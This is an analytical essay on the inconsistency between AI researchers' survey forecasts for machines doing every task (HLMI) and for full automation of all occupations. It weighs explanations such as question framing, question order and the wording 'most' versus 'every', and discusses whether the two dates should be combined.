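In 2016, Grace and colleagues listed the question about occupations as one of three ways to get a date for HLMI, rather than as a question about a different event, and called it "logically similar". AI Impacts filed the 2022 answers to that question under "HLMI timelines via automation of labor". The survey team calls the gap surprising and says it does not know the cause.

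### Why the two forecasts contradict each other

A surgeon examines patients, plans operations, cuts, stitches and writes notes. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and so they can do the surgeon's job. The same goes for any other job that consists of tasks. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, and for any year $t$

$$P(\text{FAOL by }t)\ \ge\ P(\text{HLMI by }t).$$

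The 2023 forecasts break this rule. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but when Adamczewski reran the analysis, FAOL did not reach a 20% chance until about 2051. Respondents therefore gave FAOL less than half the probability of HLMI by 2047, when it should have been at least as likely.

HLMI covers every task, including deciding what to do next, so the need for somebody to make that decision doesn't make a job more than a list of tasks. If anything, FAOL should come first, since a machine could do a job better overall while still being worse than people at one or two parts of it.

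The same problem appears in forecasts for single jobs. The 2023 respondents expected the jobs of AI researcher and surgeon to become automatable after HLMI, although the 2016 respondents had put surgeon eight years before it.

Each respondent dated only one of the two milestones, so the contradiction is between two groups of researchers, not within any one person's answers.

### Causes that the data rule out

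Chance differences between the two groups cannot explain the gap, because the survey software assigned people to the questions at random and a gap of about 70 years or more has now appeared three times. The gap also appears among people from the same region. In 2016, respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104 years away, while those with North American degrees put them at 74 and 169 years.

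The averaging method cannot be the main cause either, because the gap is already there in the raw answers. These are the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
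| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The typical respondent expected a 10% chance of FAOL to take twice as long to arrive as a 50% chance of HLMI. The median estimate for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, which is longer than the estimates of at least 85% of the people who dated HLMI.

The last row compares FAOL at 50 years with HLMI at 40 because the HLMI question stops there. This mismatch cannot have caused the gap, which is just as clear at 20 years, which both questions cover, and among people who gave years instead of probabilities. Even with ten extra years, the median chance of FAOL was only a fifth of HLMI's.

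The averaging does affect the size of the gap, though. Adamczewski plotted the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 from each respondent's fitted curve, and found two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The HLMI answers don't split this way. When a group divides like this, the 50% year is roughly the year when the two camps balance.

The 2116 date could therefore shift by decades if a modest share of respondents moved from one camp to the other. This sensitivity may partly explain why the date fell by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. FAOL does not reach an 80% chance until 2843, compared with 2110 for HLMI, because so many respondents gave FAOL almost no chance for centuries.

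Some of this polarisation may come from how the questions were framed. People asked how likely FAOL was by set years were far more sceptical than people asked when it would reach set probabilities. Adamczewski acknowledges that framing explains part of the apparent disagreement among experts.

### Causes that may contribute

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for wars, economic collapse or anything else that might stop research, which should make their dates somewhat later.

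Suppose FAOL and HLMI are the same event, with a 50% chance by 2047 if science continues undisturbed. The overall chance would fall below 20% only if the chance of undisturbed science until then were below 40%. Respondents would therefore have had to expect a more than 60% chance of a disaster within 24 years that was bad enough to derail AI research. That seems far too high for a group that expected truck driving and retail sales to become automatable by about 2035, in answers to questions that also didn't tell them to assume undisturbed science. That instruction probably explains a few years of the gap at most.

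The questions that come before FAOL are a more promising explanation. The last of them asks for a job that will be among the last to be automated, so respondents reach FAOL thinking of a job that is very hard to automate and having already written down a distant year for it. People who get the HLMI question have no such example in mind.

The 2016 answers fit this explanation. The median respondent gave the job they had named an even chance of being automated within 100 years, and Grace and colleagues report the same median for all occupations (AI Impacts' own page on that survey gives 90). Many people may have repeated their previous answer. But this explanation must be incomplete, because respondents also dated the automation of AI researchers later than HLMI, and they gave that date before they were asked to name a last job. The team could test the effect by asking some respondents the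 FAOL question without the questions before it, but its published results include no such comparison.

The January 2024 preprint from Grace and colleagues adds two possible misreadings, based on the team's experience testing the questions. People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also give the year when employers will actually have replaced everyone, even though the question tells them to ignore adoption.

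Both misreadings could easily delay the date for nurses or plumbers, but they do little to explain the late date for AI researchers. That job involves little physical work, and AI labs would be among the quickest employers to adopt a machine that could do it.

That leaves the possibility that respondents see an occupation as more than its tasks, whatever the definitions imply. They may think of a "task" as something short with a clear result, like the benchmarks they use every day. A job goes on for years, and much of it is noticing problems that nobody has written down. If respondents pictured "every task" as a very long list of benchmarks, they could, without contradicting themselves, expect machines to complete the list long before machines could replace a surgeon.

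Another part of the survey gives this a little support. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress into the future, and the median area reached human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Perhaps people estimating when HLMI will arrive are thinking mainly of the kind of progress they see in their own field. The evidence is weak because areas such as speech recognition do not together cover all human work.

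### "Most" and "every" in other surveys

Two other surveys used different definitions, and they suggest that much depends on how literally people take the word "every".

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. It defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks were those listed in the O\*NET database, so respondents were forecasting when machines could do the work that makes up real jobs. The definition had no condition about cost. The 289 people who answered gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2060.

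That is an easier target than "every task better and more cheaply", so its date should have been earlier. But when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 HLMI answers with their own averaging method, they got 2058, almost the same year.

They also put the original HLMI wording to people who had taken the 2016 survey. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2076 date is later than the 2060 from the easier definition, as expected, but with so few people the shift from 2062 could be chance. AI Impacts warns that the changed definitions make much of the 2019 data hard to compare with its own.

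The other survey, Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), defined high-level machine intelligence as a computer's ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". According to Grace and colleagues, the median date for a 50% chance of this was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

| What machines must be able to do | Survey | 50% year |
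|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of the tasks in jobs | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2060 |
| Every task | AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 (2058 as reanalysed) |
| Most professions | Walsh, 2017 | 2061 to 2065 |
| Every occupation | AI Impacts, 2016 | 2138 |

Three of these definitions differ considerably in how demanding they are, yet their dates fall within a few years of one another, and only "every occupation" is dated much later. Mentioning jobs does not seem enough to produce a late date, because Walsh's respondents gave earlier dates for professions and Zhang's gave earlier dates for the tasks in them.

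A likely explanation is that people read "every task" loosely, as "practically every task", and give much the same answer as they would for 90%. Having to name one of the last jobs to go makes it harder to read "every occupation" that way. This would also explain why the date for AI researcher can be later than the date for HLMI, since research could be one of the exceptions people overlook when they date "every task". But the four results come from different samples and years, and use different averaging methods. To test the idea properly, a survey would have to randomly assign respondents to questions that say "most" or "every".

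### One date or two

Adamczewski argues for combining the two questions because they should have the same answer. He gave the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight and took the median of respondents' curves instead of the mean. The combined forecast reaches a 20% chance in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

His main argument is that readers will remember a single number whatever the survey team does, and that publishing two lets them pick whichever suits their existing views. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that few people still discuss the later forecast, FAOL.

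Grace (2022), the survey's lead author, had already pointed to the same problem in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, describing that year's headline date for HLMI as "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation of labor.

One objection to combining the task and occupation answers is that researchers have no settled opinion to report if their answer depends so heavily on the wording. Adamczewski replies in a footnote that the survey team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ widely, so anyone who rejects merging on principle should reject that too.

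The reply is fair but not decisive. Under those two framings, respondents give points on a single curve for a single event. With tasks and occupations, they quite possibly had different events in mind, in which case the average is not a forecast of either. Combining the figures also obscures the early dates. HLMI alone reaches a 20% chance in 2031, 17 years before the combined forecast, although some of that difference comes from using the median. Adamczewski himself has only "moderate" confidence that combining the questions is an improvement.

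The combined date doesn't help to rank occupations. It hides the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations without explaining it, and a reader comparing coding with other work needs to know whether tasks and jobs are on the same scale.

### What the gap implies about the order of jobs

The gap could mean that respondents expect a long tail of very hard occupations. In that case, 2116 is the date for the last few jobs and is little guide to when the rest could be automated. Respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks and sell goods about 80 years earlier. The gap doesn't show whether programming could be automated that early or is in the tail, where many respondents placed computing and mathematical work.

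The gap could also be purely an effect of wording, with the word "occupation" making people give later dates for the same event. The wording cannot add a fixed 70 years, since respondents put truck driving only about 12 years away, but it could multiply the time until each job is automated. FAOL was about four times as far away as HLMI in 2023, so if the same factor applied to every job, truck driving would have been only about three years away had the survey presented it as a task. This would leave the order of the jobs unchanged but make every job look too late compared with every task.

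Or respondents may be right that a job is harder to automate than the tasks one would list to describe it. The date for a coding task would then be the earliest plausible date for a programmer's job, and the delay between the two would be unknown. The survey offers one rough measure of such a delay, the 11 years or more between automating the writing of a machine-learning paper and replacing the researcher, but the answers don't show that the delay for programmers would be similar.

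More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published data cannot distinguish between them. Comparisons between two tasks remain valid under all three, because respondents applied the same test to both. Comparisons between two jobs also remain valid, unless the wording moves some jobs' dates later by much more than others'.

When a task is compared with a job, an unknown part of the difference between their dates has nothing to do with the kind of work if the wording matters or if jobs are more than their tasks. Even if the long tail explains the whole gap between "every task" and "every occupation", only the job has to meet a cost condition. Respondents dated the payment website before truck driving, but they were not forecasting that web developers will be automatable before truck drivers.
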